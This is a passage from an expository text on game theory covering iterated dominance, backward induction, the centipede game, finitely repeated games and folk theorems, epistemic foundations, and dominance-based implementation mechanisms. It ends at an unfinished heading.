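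Each strategy we remove in this way is weakly dominated. When we consider a decision, all the remaining strategies lead to the same ending after any given action there. Switching to the backward-induction action therefore gives the player strictly more if the others allow play to reach that decision, and the same if they don't. The profiles that remain at the end include the subgame perfect equilibrium, and they all give the same payoffs as it does.

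The *centipede game* shows how much difference this makes. In a version from Osborne and Rubinstein, two players take turns deciding whether to stop. Stopping at decisions 1 to 6 gives (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6), and continuing to the end gives (6, 5). With duplicates merged, player 1's strategies lead to this table:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Stop at 2 | Stop at 4 | Stop at 6 | Never stop |
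|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop at 1** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Stop at 3** | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Stop at 5** | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| **Never stop** | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 5 |

Strict dominance removes nothing, because each row is the best reply to one of the columns and all the columns tie if player 1 stops at once. But "Never stop" is weakly dominated for player 2, because "Stop at 6" gives 6 instead of 5 in the last row and the same payoff elsewhere. Once that column is gone, "Never stop" is weakly dominated for player 1. Removing the last remaining column and the last remaining row in turn takes six steps and leaves both players stopping at their first opportunity.

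Other orders can remove the subgame perfect equilibrium itself. This happened in the four-decision game, where removing everything possible in each round eliminated player 2's equilibrium plan to stop at decision 2. The ending stayed the same there, but in games with ties the order can change the payoffs too:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

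M weakly dominates both T and B. If we remove only T, R weakly dominates L, and removing L leaves payoffs of (2, 1). If we remove only B, L weakly dominates R, and removing R leaves payoffs of (1, 1).

In 1997, Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels introduced a restriction called *nice weak dominance* and proved that it keeps the remaining payoffs from depending on the order of removal. We may remove a strategy only if, whenever the player choosing gets the same payoff from it and from the strategy that dominates it, every other player also gets the same payoff from both. T and B meet this condition. L and R don't, because against M they give the column player the same payoff but give the row player different payoffs, 1 and 2. Every order now leaves M with both L and R, so (1, 1) and (2, 1) both remain possible.

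Relevant ties can also stop weak dominance from reaching a single ending. In an example that Apt and Simon discuss, player 1 chooses between two branches. In the first, player 2 picks (0, 0) or (2, 0). In the second, player 1 picks (1, 1) or (0, 0). Only player 1's plan to take the second branch and then pick (0, 0) is weakly dominated. Player 2 is indifferent between (0, 0) and (2, 0), so player 1 may reasonably choose either branch, depending on what player 2 is likely to do.

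Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, show that the backward order still works despite ties if, in every subgame, all subgame perfect equilibria give each player the same payoff. Finite two-player games of perfect information meet this condition when the players' interests are directly opposed. In those games, we can also remove all weakly dominated strategies at once in each round, and a game with n possible results needs at most n − 1 rounds. Chess has three results, so two rounds would be enough if the rules guarantee that the game ends, although the table of strategies is too large to write out.

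Weak dominance can still remove more than conditional dominance. In an example from Chen and Micali, player 1 always gets 1 from action b, while action a gives 1 or 0 depending on a choice by player 2, who gets 0 either way. Conditional elimination keeps a because it is as good as b if player 1 is certain it will give 1. Weak dominance removes a because b is never worse and sometimes better. A cautious player, who gives at least a tiny probability to the choice that yields 0, prefers b. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, shows that if players are cautious in this sense and explain each other's moves as rationally as they can, the strategies they may choose are exactly those that survive repeated removal of all weakly dominated strategies.

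## When do the arguments force one outcome, and when do they only permit it?

A profile that passes the single-deviation test may be one of many subgame perfect equilibria. Iterated strict dominance can rule out the others, but when applied to the normal form of a multi-stage game, it often stops before doing so. We can rule out more by working backward and applying dominance to the choices at one history at a time.

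### A theorem that uses both arguments

We start with the histories where only one stage remains. For each, we write a table of the available actions and the final payoffs they lead to, then remove strictly dominated actions in rounds. If only one combination of actions is left, we record its payoffs as the value of that history. We then move back a stage and make new tables, using the payoffs each player gets if play continues according to the solutions already found. If chance intervenes between stages, we use expected payoffs.

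If every table reduces to a single combination, the profile made up of those combinations is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even when players can randomise.

To prove this, let s\* be this profile. The recorded values are the continuation values of s\*. The combination left in each table is a Nash equilibrium of that table, so no single deviation from s\* is profitable. By the single-deviation principle, s\* is subgame perfect.

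Let s be any subgame perfect equilibrium. At a history with one stage left, s must prescribe a Nash equilibrium of the table there. The table has only one, so s agrees with s\*. Now suppose s agrees with s\* at every history that can follow h. A player who changes only their action at h then expects the payoffs in h's table. If s did not prescribe a Nash equilibrium of that table, some player would have a profitable single deviation. So s prescribes the table's only equilibrium and agrees with s\* at h too. Repeating this step back to the start of the game shows that s and s\* are the same.

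For example, suppose an entrant can stay out, which gives it 0 and the incumbent 6, or pay 2 to enter. After entry, both firms simultaneously choose a high or low price, with the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and otherwise 5 for the firm with the low price and 0 for the other). A low price strictly dominates a high one, so the entrant would get 1 − 2 = −1 by entering, and it stays out. The threat of a price war is credible because the incumbent would want to charge a low price after entry.

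In a repeated game, filling in the later values adds the same amount to every cell of a player's table, so if iterated strict dominance solves the one-period game, it solves every table.

The uniqueness half of the proof requires only that each table have a single Nash equilibrium, so it also covers repeated matching pennies, where no action is dominated. Dominance is an easy way to show that a table has no second equilibrium.

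### When players move one at a time

If only one player has a choice at a history, the table has a single row or column, and an action strictly dominates the others if it leads to a higher value than any of them. The theorem then applies as long as no player ever has two actions tied for best.

Suppose the game has no chance moves and no relevant ties. Then different actions at a history lead to different endings, and the player who moves there gets different payoffs from them. Exactly one action is therefore best at each history, so the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. Apt and Simon prove this by the same backward argument.

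The condition is stronger than necessary. If a player can choose between actions worth 2, 0 and 0, the tie between the two worse actions doesn't matter. But in games with chance moves, ruling out ties between endings is not enough, because an even gamble between 0 and 2 has the same expected payoff as a sure 1.

### Three kinds of uniqueness

A game can have only one subgame perfect equilibrium and still have many Nash equilibria. Those Nash equilibria may all lead to the same play or to different play, so it matters which kind of uniqueness a proof establishes.

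| Game | One subgame perfect equilibrium | One Nash equilibrium | One Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry game | Yes | No | No |
| Centipede game | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-period prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the entry game, the empty threat supports a different outcome from the subgame perfect one. In the six-decision centipede game, however, player 1 stops at once in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose play sometimes went further, and consider the latest ending that could occur. If play could finish without anyone stopping, player 2 would gain by stopping at decision 6. If the latest ending were a stop at decision k, continuing at k − 1 would always lead to that stop, so the player moving at k − 1 would get 1 more by stopping there.

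Both players must therefore plan to stop at their first decision, at least if they don't randomise. Their plans for their other two decisions can be anything, so each player has four possible strategies and the game has 16 Nash equilibria. As Apt and Simon point out, merging the duplicate strategies leaves one equilibrium.

This kind of multiplicity is hard to avoid in a multi-stage game. A player's plan for play after their own deviation affects neither their equilibrium payoff nor what anyone else could gain by deviating, so Nash equilibrium does not restrict it.

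A game can also have one Nash outcome and several subgame perfect equilibria. Suppose player 1 can take a payoff of 2 or let player 2 decide whether player 1 gets 1 or 0, and player 2 doesn't care which. Player 1 always takes the 2, but either plan for player 2 can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

### Why no Nash equilibrium cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every period on the equilibrium path, so even empty threats cannot sustain cooperation. Dall'Ara proves this in *Repeated Games with Observable Actions* by working back from the last period.

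Suppose some Nash equilibrium includes cooperation on path. Take the last period in which cooperation can occur, and let h be an on-path history in that period at which player i cooperates with positive probability. After h, both players defect in every later period, so player i gets 1 in each.

Player i could instead defect at h and in every later period. At h, player i gains 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other player defects. In each later period, a player who defects gets either 5 or 1, so player i does at least as well as under the original profile, whatever punishment the other player has planned. The deviation is profitable, contradicting the assumption that the profile is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works if players discount later payoffs.

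The proof depends on the fact that punishment cannot force a player's payoff below what mutual defection gives. A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to in one period when the player responds optimally. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection. More generally, if every equilibrium of a one-period game gives every player only their minmax payoff, then in every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game, the players play a one-period equilibrium in each period on the equilibrium path.

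Off-path plans can still vary. In the twice-repeated game, consider what each player may plan for the second period:

| First-period result | What a Nash equilibrium requires of the player |
|---|---|
| Both defected | Defect |
| Only the other player cooperated | Defect |
| Only this player cooperated | Anything |
| Both cooperated | Anything |

The second row is necessary because otherwise the other player could cooperate first and then defect, earning 0 + 5 = 5 instead of 2. A player who randomises may cooperate there with probability up to 1/4, since the other player then expects at most 0 + 2 from deviating. The last row allows any action because one player's deviation cannot lead to mutual cooperation. Without randomness, each player has four strategies that fit the table, which gives 16 Nash equilibria, only one of which is subgame perfect.

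Iterated strict dominance on the strategy table left cooperation possible in both periods. Nash equilibrium rules out this cooperation because it also requires players' beliefs about each other to be correct.

### A dominant action that players do not take

It might seem that the proof works because defection is strictly dominant in each period. To see that this isn't enough, add an action called Punish, which hurts both the player who takes it and the other player:

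| | Cooperate | Defect | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −1 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Punish** | −1, −3 | −1, −2 | −4, −4 |

Defection is still strictly dominant because it yields 5 against cooperation, 1 against defection and −2 against punishment, in each case more than either alternative.

Suppose the players play this game twice. Both plan to cooperate in the first period. In the second, both defect if both cooperated, and otherwise both punish. Following this plan gives each player 3 + 1 = 4. A player who defects in the first period gets 5, then at most −2 against punishment, for a total of at most 3. Punishing in the first period gives even less. After both cooperate, defecting in the second period is each player's best reply. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although both players take a strictly dominated action in the first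 period.

It is not subgame perfect, because neither player would want to carry out the punishment. If the other player punishes, defecting in reply gives −2 and punishing gives −4. The combined theorem implies that the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to defect at every history, which gives each player 2.

The earlier proof fails because a player who always defects can now be sure of only −2 per period, although mutual defection gives each player 1. The minmax payoff is now below the equilibrium payoff, which makes punishment possible. In a longer game, the players can cooperate in every period except the last. Over ten periods, each player then gets 9 × 3 + 1 = 28, compared with 10 if both always defect.

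The threat can also leave one player with less than the 2 that permanent defection would give. Suppose player 1 cooperates in the first period while player 2 defects, and both defect in the second. If player 1 instead defects in the first period, player 2 punishes in the second. Player 1 gets 0 + 1 = 1 by cooperating in the first period and 1 − 2 = −1 by defecting, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, and player 2 gets 6.

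Dall'Ara gives an example with only two actions per player. Player 1 accepts −1 in the first period, although the other action would give 0, because refusing would lead to a loss of more than 1 in the second. As above, player 2 threatens to play a strictly dominated action, so the threat is not credible once the second period arrives.

### When punishment is credible

If the one-period game has more than one equilibrium, players can use a good one as a reward and a bad one as a punishment. Consider this game:

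| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **E** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players choose D or both choose E, neither gains by switching. C is strictly dominated by choosing D with probability 9/10 and E with probability 1/10. This mix yields payoffs of 4.5, 2.7 and 0.1 against C, D and E, while C yields 4, 0 and 0, so no equilibrium of the one-period game uses C.

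Over two periods, however, both players can choose C in the first period, then D if both chose C and E otherwise. Each gets 4 + 3 = 7, while a player who switches to D in the first period gets 5 + 1 = 6. Since (D, D) and (E, E) are both equilibria of the one-period game, no player gains from a single deviation in the second period either, so the profile is subgame perfect.

To see how a dominated action becomes a best reply, we can fill in the second-period payoffs:

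| First period | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 7, 7 | 1, 6 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 6, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **E** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, later play can depend on the first-period result, and each player gets a second-period bonus of 2 if both choose C in the first. If the players discount the second period by a factor δ, following the plan yields 4 + 3δ and deviating yields 5 + δ, so the plan works when δ is at least 1/2.

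The game has 848 subgame perfect equilibria without randomness. After each of the nine first-period results, the players can continue with either D or E, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible responses. For each set of responses, we can check which first-period choices are equilibria. The 848 profiles produce five paths:

| Both choose | Payoff to each player | Number of profiles |
|---|---|---|
| C, then D | 7 | 64 |
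| D, then D | 6 | 256 |
| D, then E | 4 | 256 |
| E, then D | 4 | 256 |
| E, then E | 2 | 16 |

Choosing E after a deviation would fail the earlier check for joint deviations, because each player would get 2 more if both switched to D.

### What becomes possible in a long game

Two theorems by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna show which payoffs these threats can support in a long enough game. Both concern payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff and are feasible, meaning that players could achieve them on average by varying their actions over time.

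*Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1987) contains the theorem about empty threats. If each player has a one-period Nash equilibrium payoff strictly above their minmax payoff, then every payoff combination of the kind just described is close to the average payoffs in some Nash equilibrium of a long enough game.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, reach the same conclusion for subgame perfect equilibria under stronger conditions. Each player must have at least two different one-period equilibrium payoffs. With three or more players, the set of feasible payoffs must also have as many dimensions as there are players. Contou-Carrère and Tomala (2010), in *Finitely repeated games with semi-standard monitoring*, state both sets of conditions and note that the original theorems were for pure strategies.

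| One-period game | Equilibrium payoffs | Minmax payoff | 1987 condition | 1985 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma with Punish | 1 | −2 | Yes | No |
| Game with C, D and E | 3 and 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The payoffs in the table leave out randomness. In the game with C, D and E, a long game can support quite unequal results. Suppose player 1 alternates between D and C while player 2 always chooses C, and both choose D in the last period. After any deviation, both choose E from then on. Over 21 periods, player 1 gets 93 and player 2 gets 43, or about 4.43 and 2.05 per period. Player 2 would get 3 per period if both always chose D, but cannot gain by deviating. In period 19, for example, player 2 gets 0 + 4 + 3 = 7 over the last three periods by choosing C as planned, and 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 by switching to D.

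This example is simple because the punishment is itself a one-period equilibrium and holds the deviator to the minmax payoff. In other games, holding a player to their minmax payoff may lower the punishers' own payoffs, so they need an incentive to do it. The proof of the 1985 theorem therefore uses a temporary punishment and then a phase that rewards the punishers. The condition on dimensions allows them to be rewarded without also rewarding the deviator.

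Near the end, there is no time left for this. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, Smith (1995) instead has players finish with a fixed number of periods in which they cycle through good one-period equilibria. If someone deviates late, they switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. The number of these final periods doesn't depend on the length of the game, so their effect on the average payoff becomes negligible as the game gets longer.

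Smith also shows that not every player needs two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-period game. In one of his examples, players 1 and 2 each get 2 in every one-period equilibrium, while player 3 gets 2 or 3. To get 3 at the end, player 3 may take an otherwise unattractive action beforehand. While player 3 does so, the game between players 1 and 2 has a different equilibrium, in which player 2 gets 1. Player 2 can then be rewarded or punished as well, and players 2 and 3 together can change what player 1 gets. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one subgame perfect equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least 5 periods, and player 1 only if it lasts at least 19.

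If this process reaches every player, the conclusion of the 1985 theorem holds, as long as no two players have identical interests. Any player it never reaches gets the same payoff per period in every subgame perfect equilibrium, however long the game is. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the process cannot start because neither player has a second equilibrium payoff. Demeze-Jouatsa later found a counterexample to Smith's proof, but proved the characterisation another way.

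Later work drops these conditions. González-Díaz (2006), in *Finitely repeated games*, characterises the payoffs that Nash equilibria can approximate, and *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (2020) does the same for pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibria.

In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), Benoît and Krishna argue that the important question is whether the end of the game offers a large enough threat. Having two equilibria can provide one, and so can the refundable deposits of Salizzoni and colleagues. Benoît and Krishna suggest that even the gold watch some companies give to retiring employees may work as one.

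Removing the last period does not always create such a threat. In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, a prisoner's dilemma repeats forever, but the discount factor from one period to the next falls towards 1/2 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone cooperator gets −3. If a lone defector gets 5, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Far into the game, defecting gains 3 at once, while future cooperation is worth only about 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2. If a lone defector gets 4, defecting gains only 2 at once. Future cooperation is always worth slightly more than 2, so the players can sustain it.

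### Why strict incentives are not enough

The two-period game with C, D and E has 848 equilibria, and in all of them every single deviation makes the deviator strictly worse off. An equilibrium with strict incentives therefore need not be unique. Strict incentives mean only that each action is best if everyone else follows the profile, and another action may be best under a different profile.

Strict incentives imply a unique equilibrium if players move one at a time, because working backward then finds only one best action at each decision. With simultaneous moves, there can be more than one equilibrium even in the last stage. For example, if D is the only best reply to D and E is the only best reply to E, then (D, D) and (E, E) are both equilibria of that stage.

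### How ties create more equilibria

If a player is indifferent between two optimal actions, both pass the single-deviation test. The player can also choose differently after different histories, which may change what other players want to do earlier.

Suppose an employee can work or shirk. Working costs the employee 1 and gives a manager 3. The manager then decides whether to award a bonus of 2 from the company's money, and doesn't care either way. All four of the manager's possible plans are subgame perfect when combined with the employee's best reply:

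| When the manager awards the bonus | Employee's payoff from working | Employee's payoff from shirking | Employee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after work | 1 | 0 | Work |
| Always | 1 | 2 | Shirk |
| Never | −1 | 0 | Shirk |
| Only after shirking | −1 | 2 | Shirk |

The tie has the same effect as a second equilibrium in the game with C, D and E, because the manager can use it to reward work. But very small payoff changes can determine the result. If awarding a bonus costs the manager 0.01, the manager never awards one, and the employee shirks in the only subgame perfect equilibrium. If the manager instead gains 0.01 by rewarding work and loses 0.01 by rewarding shirking, the employee works in the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

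Some ties affect payoffs much less. In a version of the apple-splitting game that Apt and Simon describe, a proposer asks for a whole-number percentage of some good, and a responder accepts or rejects. The responder is indifferent only when the proposer asks for 100%. If the responder would accept that proposal with probability q, the proposer expects 100q from making it and can be sure of 99 by asking for 99%. There are infinitely many subgame perfect equilibria, one or more for each q, but the proposer always expects between 99 and 100. With two apples, the same tie could reduce the proposer's payoff by half the total.

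Apt and Simon also give a condition under which all subgame perfect equilibria have the same payoffs, even with ties, in finite games where players move one at a time. Whenever a player can switch strategies without changing their own payoff, the switch must leave everyone else's payoff unchanged too. The bonus game violates this condition because the manager's choice changes the employee's payoff but not the manager's. Chess satisfies it because two outcomes that give one player the same payoff must be the same result, so they also give the opponent the same payoff. A player may have several winning moves, and so many equilibrium strategies, but every subgame perfect equilibrium of chess ends with the same result.

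## What do the arguments assume about players, and do people play as they predict?

The equilibrium definitions assume that players' expectations about each other are correct. Suppose the employee in the bonus game works in the hope of a bonus, and the manager, who doesn't care either way, doesn't award it. Both acted rationally given their beliefs. But the employee gets −1 and could have had at least 0 by shirking, so no Nash equilibrium leads to this result.

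*Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno, 2018) gives a similar example and identifies what is missing, for finite games in which players move one at a time. Suppose that at every decision play reaches, the player who moves is rational, has no false beliefs and is certain what would follow each available action. The players then act as they would in some Nash equilibrium. Guaranteeing the backward-induction outcome also requires the first player to believe that the next player would meet these conditions after any move, that the next player would believe the same of the player after that, and so on.

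Iterated strict dominance doesn't require players to have correct expectations, but each round after the first requires one more level of belief in the others' rationality. The game with two vendors and 11 locations takes five rounds, so a vendor who reasons all the way to the middle needs four levels: "I believe you believe I believe you believe I'm rational."

If this chain never ends, the players have *common belief in rationality*, and the strategies they can choose are those that survive iterated strict dominance. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) addresses this result, which Adam Brandenburger calls the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory, the study of what players know and believe.

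Each belief can fall slightly short of certainty. In the earlier three-round game, the column player prefers L to R as long as it believes the chance that the row player chooses the dominated strategy B is below 1/4. Some beliefs can also be missing. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (2024) studies groups in which, for example, one player believes that a second is rational but does not believe that a third is. Elimination can then rely only on the beliefs that players actually hold about each other's rationality and beliefs.

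### Aumann's case for backward induction

Working backward through a multi-stage game seems to require players to keep believing that the others are rational, even after seeing them make unexpected moves.

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, Aumann (1995) proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move one at a time. As Apt and Simon explain, his model has a set of possible states, each fixing everyone's strategy. Players know their own strategies but may be unable to tell some states apart. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

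The theorem assumes a strong kind of rationality, which Aumann calls *substantive*. Players must choose rationally at every decision, including those they know they won't reach. In the six-decision centipede game, player 1 therefore knows that player 2 would stop at decision 6, and reasons backward from there to stop at decision 1.

*Material* rationality requires sensible choices only at decisions that play reaches, and common knowledge of it does not always rule out empty threats. In the entry game, it could be common knowledge that the entrant will stay out and that the incumbent would fight entry. The entrant is then right to stay out, and the incumbent never chooses irrationally because it never has to choose.

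### The problem of surprising moves

Critics of backward induction ask what player 2 should think if player 1 continues at decision 1 of the centipede game. If it were common knowledge that both players were rational, player 1 would have stopped. Player 2 might conclude that player 1 is not rational, or at least doesn't reason as expected.

That conclusion could change what player 2 does. Stopping at decision 2 gives player 2 a payoff of 2. Continuing gives 1 if player 1 stops at decision 3, but if player 1 continues, player 2 can stop at decision 4 and get 4. Continuing therefore has a higher expected payoff for player 2 if player 1 will continue at decision 3 with probability above 1/3. A rational player 1 who expects player 2 to reason like this may then want to continue at decision 1.

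Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that players can rationally depart from subgame perfection even if they start with common belief in rationality, as long as that belief can break down during play. He also shows that this belief cannot last through every possible play of the game he studies. Binmore, who questioned backward induction in 1987, holds that rational players would not necessarily follow it after a deviation. Samet (1993) found opinion widely divided. Some theorists claimed that common knowledge of rationality is possible in these games and implies backward induction, while others denied this.

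Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, avoids the problem for that game by showing that common knowledge of material rationality is enough to imply that play ends at the first decision. The proof resembles the earlier one about the game's Nash equilibria. If decision 5 were the latest that play could reach, player 2 would know at decision 4 that continuing gives 3 and stopping gives 4. Continuing would then be irrational, which contradicts the assumption of common knowledge of rationality. The same argument shows that no other decision after the first can be the latest reached.

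This proof does not address what players would do after an impossible move. It also leaves open the critics' question of what player 2 should do if player 1 continues anyway. And it requires knowledge in the sense of absolute certainty. Aumann notes that even belief with probability 1 is not enough.

The two sides may also view a game differently. De Bruin argues in *Common Knowledge of Rationality in Extensive Games* (2008) that Aumann's defence treats the game as a single event but uses a principle of rationality that doesn't fit this view. He argues that Reny's objection treats the game as a series of moments and relies on implausible ways of revising beliefs. Binmore later argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge".

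Another reply is to let players treat a surprising move as a slip, as in the backward dominance procedure. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, distinguish what a player plans from what the player does. They assume that players plan by folding back and expect others to carry out their plans from now on, whatever has happened so far. If all players believe this about each other at every history, their plans are the backward-induction ones, at least when players move one at a time and there are no relevant ties. No move can disprove these beliefs, because they are about how players think rather than what they do.

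Experimenters can't easily test what people would believe after a move that nobody makes. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi 2022) illustrates this with an equilibrium of the venue game in which player 1 stays out. An experimenter can't learn what player 2 would expect after entry by offering a bet at that point, because player 1 never enters. Player 1 also has no reason to take a bet on player 2's choice of venue seriously, because the bet can't be settled if player 1 stays out.

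Siniscalchi's solution is to have players report complete strategies and bet on each other's reports. The experimenter then picks one player at random to play the game and carries out the strategies the others reported. This player receives, with equal chances, the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for having played as reported. The bets pay out even if play never reaches the history in question. The method works if players regard every surprise as possible, however unlikely.

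### How a small doubt can restore cooperation

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma many times, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Player 1 thinks there is a 5% chance that player 2 is committed to cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Otherwise, player 2 is ordinary. After any defection, both players defect until the end, because the committed type does so automatically and ordinary players do so by backward induction.

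If n periods remain and nobody has defected yet, player 1 gets at most 5 + (n − 1) = n + 4 by defecting now. The alternative is to cooperate until player 2 defects. This gives 3n against the committed type. Against an ordinary player it gives at least n − 1, because the worst that can happen is to get 0 once and 1 in every other period. The expected payoff is therefore at least

0.05 × 3n + 0.95 × (n − 1) = 1.1n − 0.95,

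which is more than n + 4 when n is at least 50. Player 1 does not become more doubtful while player 2 keeps cooperating, since the committed type would have done the same. So player 1 cooperates as long as at least 50 periods remain.

An ordinary player 2 now has a reason to imitate the committed type. With n periods left, where n is at least 51, defecting immediately gives 5 + (n − 1) = n + 4, but cooperating in this period and defecting in the next gives 3 + 5 + (n − 2) = n + 6. In a game of 1,000 periods, both players therefore cooperate for at least the first 950. If player 1 were certain that player 2 was ordinary, neither would ever cooperate.

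David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson proved a result of this kind in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). Their committed type plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They showed that the number of periods in which anyone defects has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the game's length.

A small doubt may change nothing in a short game. If the players meet only twice, cooperating first lowers player 1's payoff by at least 1 in the first period and raises it by at most 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 in the second. The backward-induction prediction is fragile in long games because a small chance of cooperation is worth more when more periods remain.

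### Getting players to a chosen outcome by iterated dominance

Economists have designed rules that lead rational players to a chosen outcome, and these rules allow a direct test of both kinds of reasoning. Abreu and Matsushima (1992) showed in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* that iterated strict dominance can lead three or more players to almost any outcome a planner might want. The outcome can depend on the players' preferences, which the players know but the planner does not. "Virtual" means the planner gets the intended outcome with probability as close to 1 as desired, but not exactly 1.

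A two-player example shows how the mechanism works. Two people each choose red or blue. They get 200 each if both choose red, 100 each if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria. Both players prefer red, but the planner wants them to choose blue.

The planner splits the game into ten pieces and adds a fine:

1. Each player secretly writes down ten choices of red or blue.
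2. The planner compares the two lists choice by choice. Each match on red pays both players 20, each match on blue pays both 10, and a mismatch pays nothing.
3. The player whose first red comes earlier in the list pays a fine of 50. If their first reds come at the same place, both pay.

If both players' lists start with red, a player who changes the first choice to blue loses 20 but avoids the fine of 50. If the other player's list starts with blue, the same change gains 10 and can't increase the fine. Starting with red is therefore strictly dominated. Once both players rule it out, the same comparison applies to the second choice, and after ten rounds of elimination only the list of ten blues remains. Each player then gets 100 and pays no fine.

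The fine must exceed what a player can gain from one piece, which is 200 divided by the number of pieces. With 1,000 pieces, a fine of 0.21 would be enough, but the argument would take 1,000 rounds. Both players also do worse by following the argument than they could by ignoring it, since two lists of ten reds would give each player 200 − 50 = 150.

Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal doubted that people would reason this far and illustrated their doubt with a game of this kind. In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992), Abreu and Matsushima defended the logic and pointed out that players choose simultaneously, so nobody sees a surprising move and the paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality do not arise.

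### The sequential version

Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, changed the mechanism so that players move in turn and see all earlier choices. In the two-player example, player 1 chooses, player 2 responds, player 1 chooses again, and so on. The *last* player to choose red now pays the fine.

In the sequential version, backward induction starts with player 2's tenth choice. If player 1 has just chosen red, red pays player 2 20 but brings a fine of 50, while blue pays 0 and leaves player 1 with the fine. If player 1 has just chosen blue, blue pays 10, while red pays 0 and brings the fine. Player 2 therefore chooses blue in either case. Player 1 expects this and also chooses blue, since red would bring a mismatch and a certain fine. The same reasoning applies to the ninth stage and so on back to the first. This starting point is why the sequential version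 fines the last red, whereas the simultaneous version fines the first red because elimination starts with the first choice.

The general version has at least three players and works as follows:

1. In each of K stages, players take turns to announce what they say are everyone's preferences.
2. In a final stage, each player announces only their own preferences.
3. With a small probability ε, the planner uses one player's final announcement to choose among options designed so that telling the truth is strictly best for that player.
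4. Otherwise, the planner picks one of the K stages at random and carries out the outcome that fits what all or all but one of the players announced there. If there is no such agreement, the planner carries out some fixed alternative.
5. The last player to disagree with the final-stage announcements pays a small fine.

Players tell the truth in the final stage because they would lose more than the fine by lying. A lie in an earlier stage can affect the outcome only if the planner picks that stage. If K is large enough, any gain from such a lie is less than the fine. By backward induction, players tell the truth in every stage, and the planner gets the intended outcome with probability at least 1 − ε.

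With a sequential mechanism, the planner doesn't have to keep announcements secret. Glazer and Perry see this as a practical advantage, and they also expected people to find such a mechanism easier to understand.

### Why the two designs correspond

In *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, Glazer and Rubinstein (1996) explain when elimination in a table can be turned into backward induction. They define a *guide* as a fixed list of which of a player's strategies to compare at each step. For any table and guide, they construct a game in which players move one at a time and backward induction gives the same outcome as following the guide, whatever the players' preferences. The first comparison in the guide becomes the last decision in the game. Their version of dominance allows ties, and they assume no player is indifferent between different outcomes.

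If the right order of elimination depends on the players' preferences, this may be impossible. In their example, the players' choices lead to one of four outcomes:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | a | b |
| **B** | c | d |

| | Player 1's ranking | Player 2's ranking | What elimination removes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | d, b, c, a | b, c, d, a | T, then R | c |
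| **Case 2** | b, c, d, a | d, c, b, a | L, then B | b |

Suppose some game with one mover at a time had c as its subgame perfect outcome in case 1 and b in case 2. We can drop any endings that lead to a, since both players always rank it last. Suppose player 1 uses the equilibrium strategy from case 2 while player 2 uses the one from case 1. In case 1, player 1 can't gain by switching to this strategy, so the outcome must be c. In case 2, player 2 is the one who has switched and can't gain, so the outcome must be b. The same pair of strategies can't lead to both outcomes, so no such game exists.

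The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism always uses the same order, so Glazer and Perry could find a sequential counterpart. Glazer and Rubinstein argue that the sequential game is simpler to solve because it shows players the order in which to make the comparisons.

### Do people follow the argument to the end?

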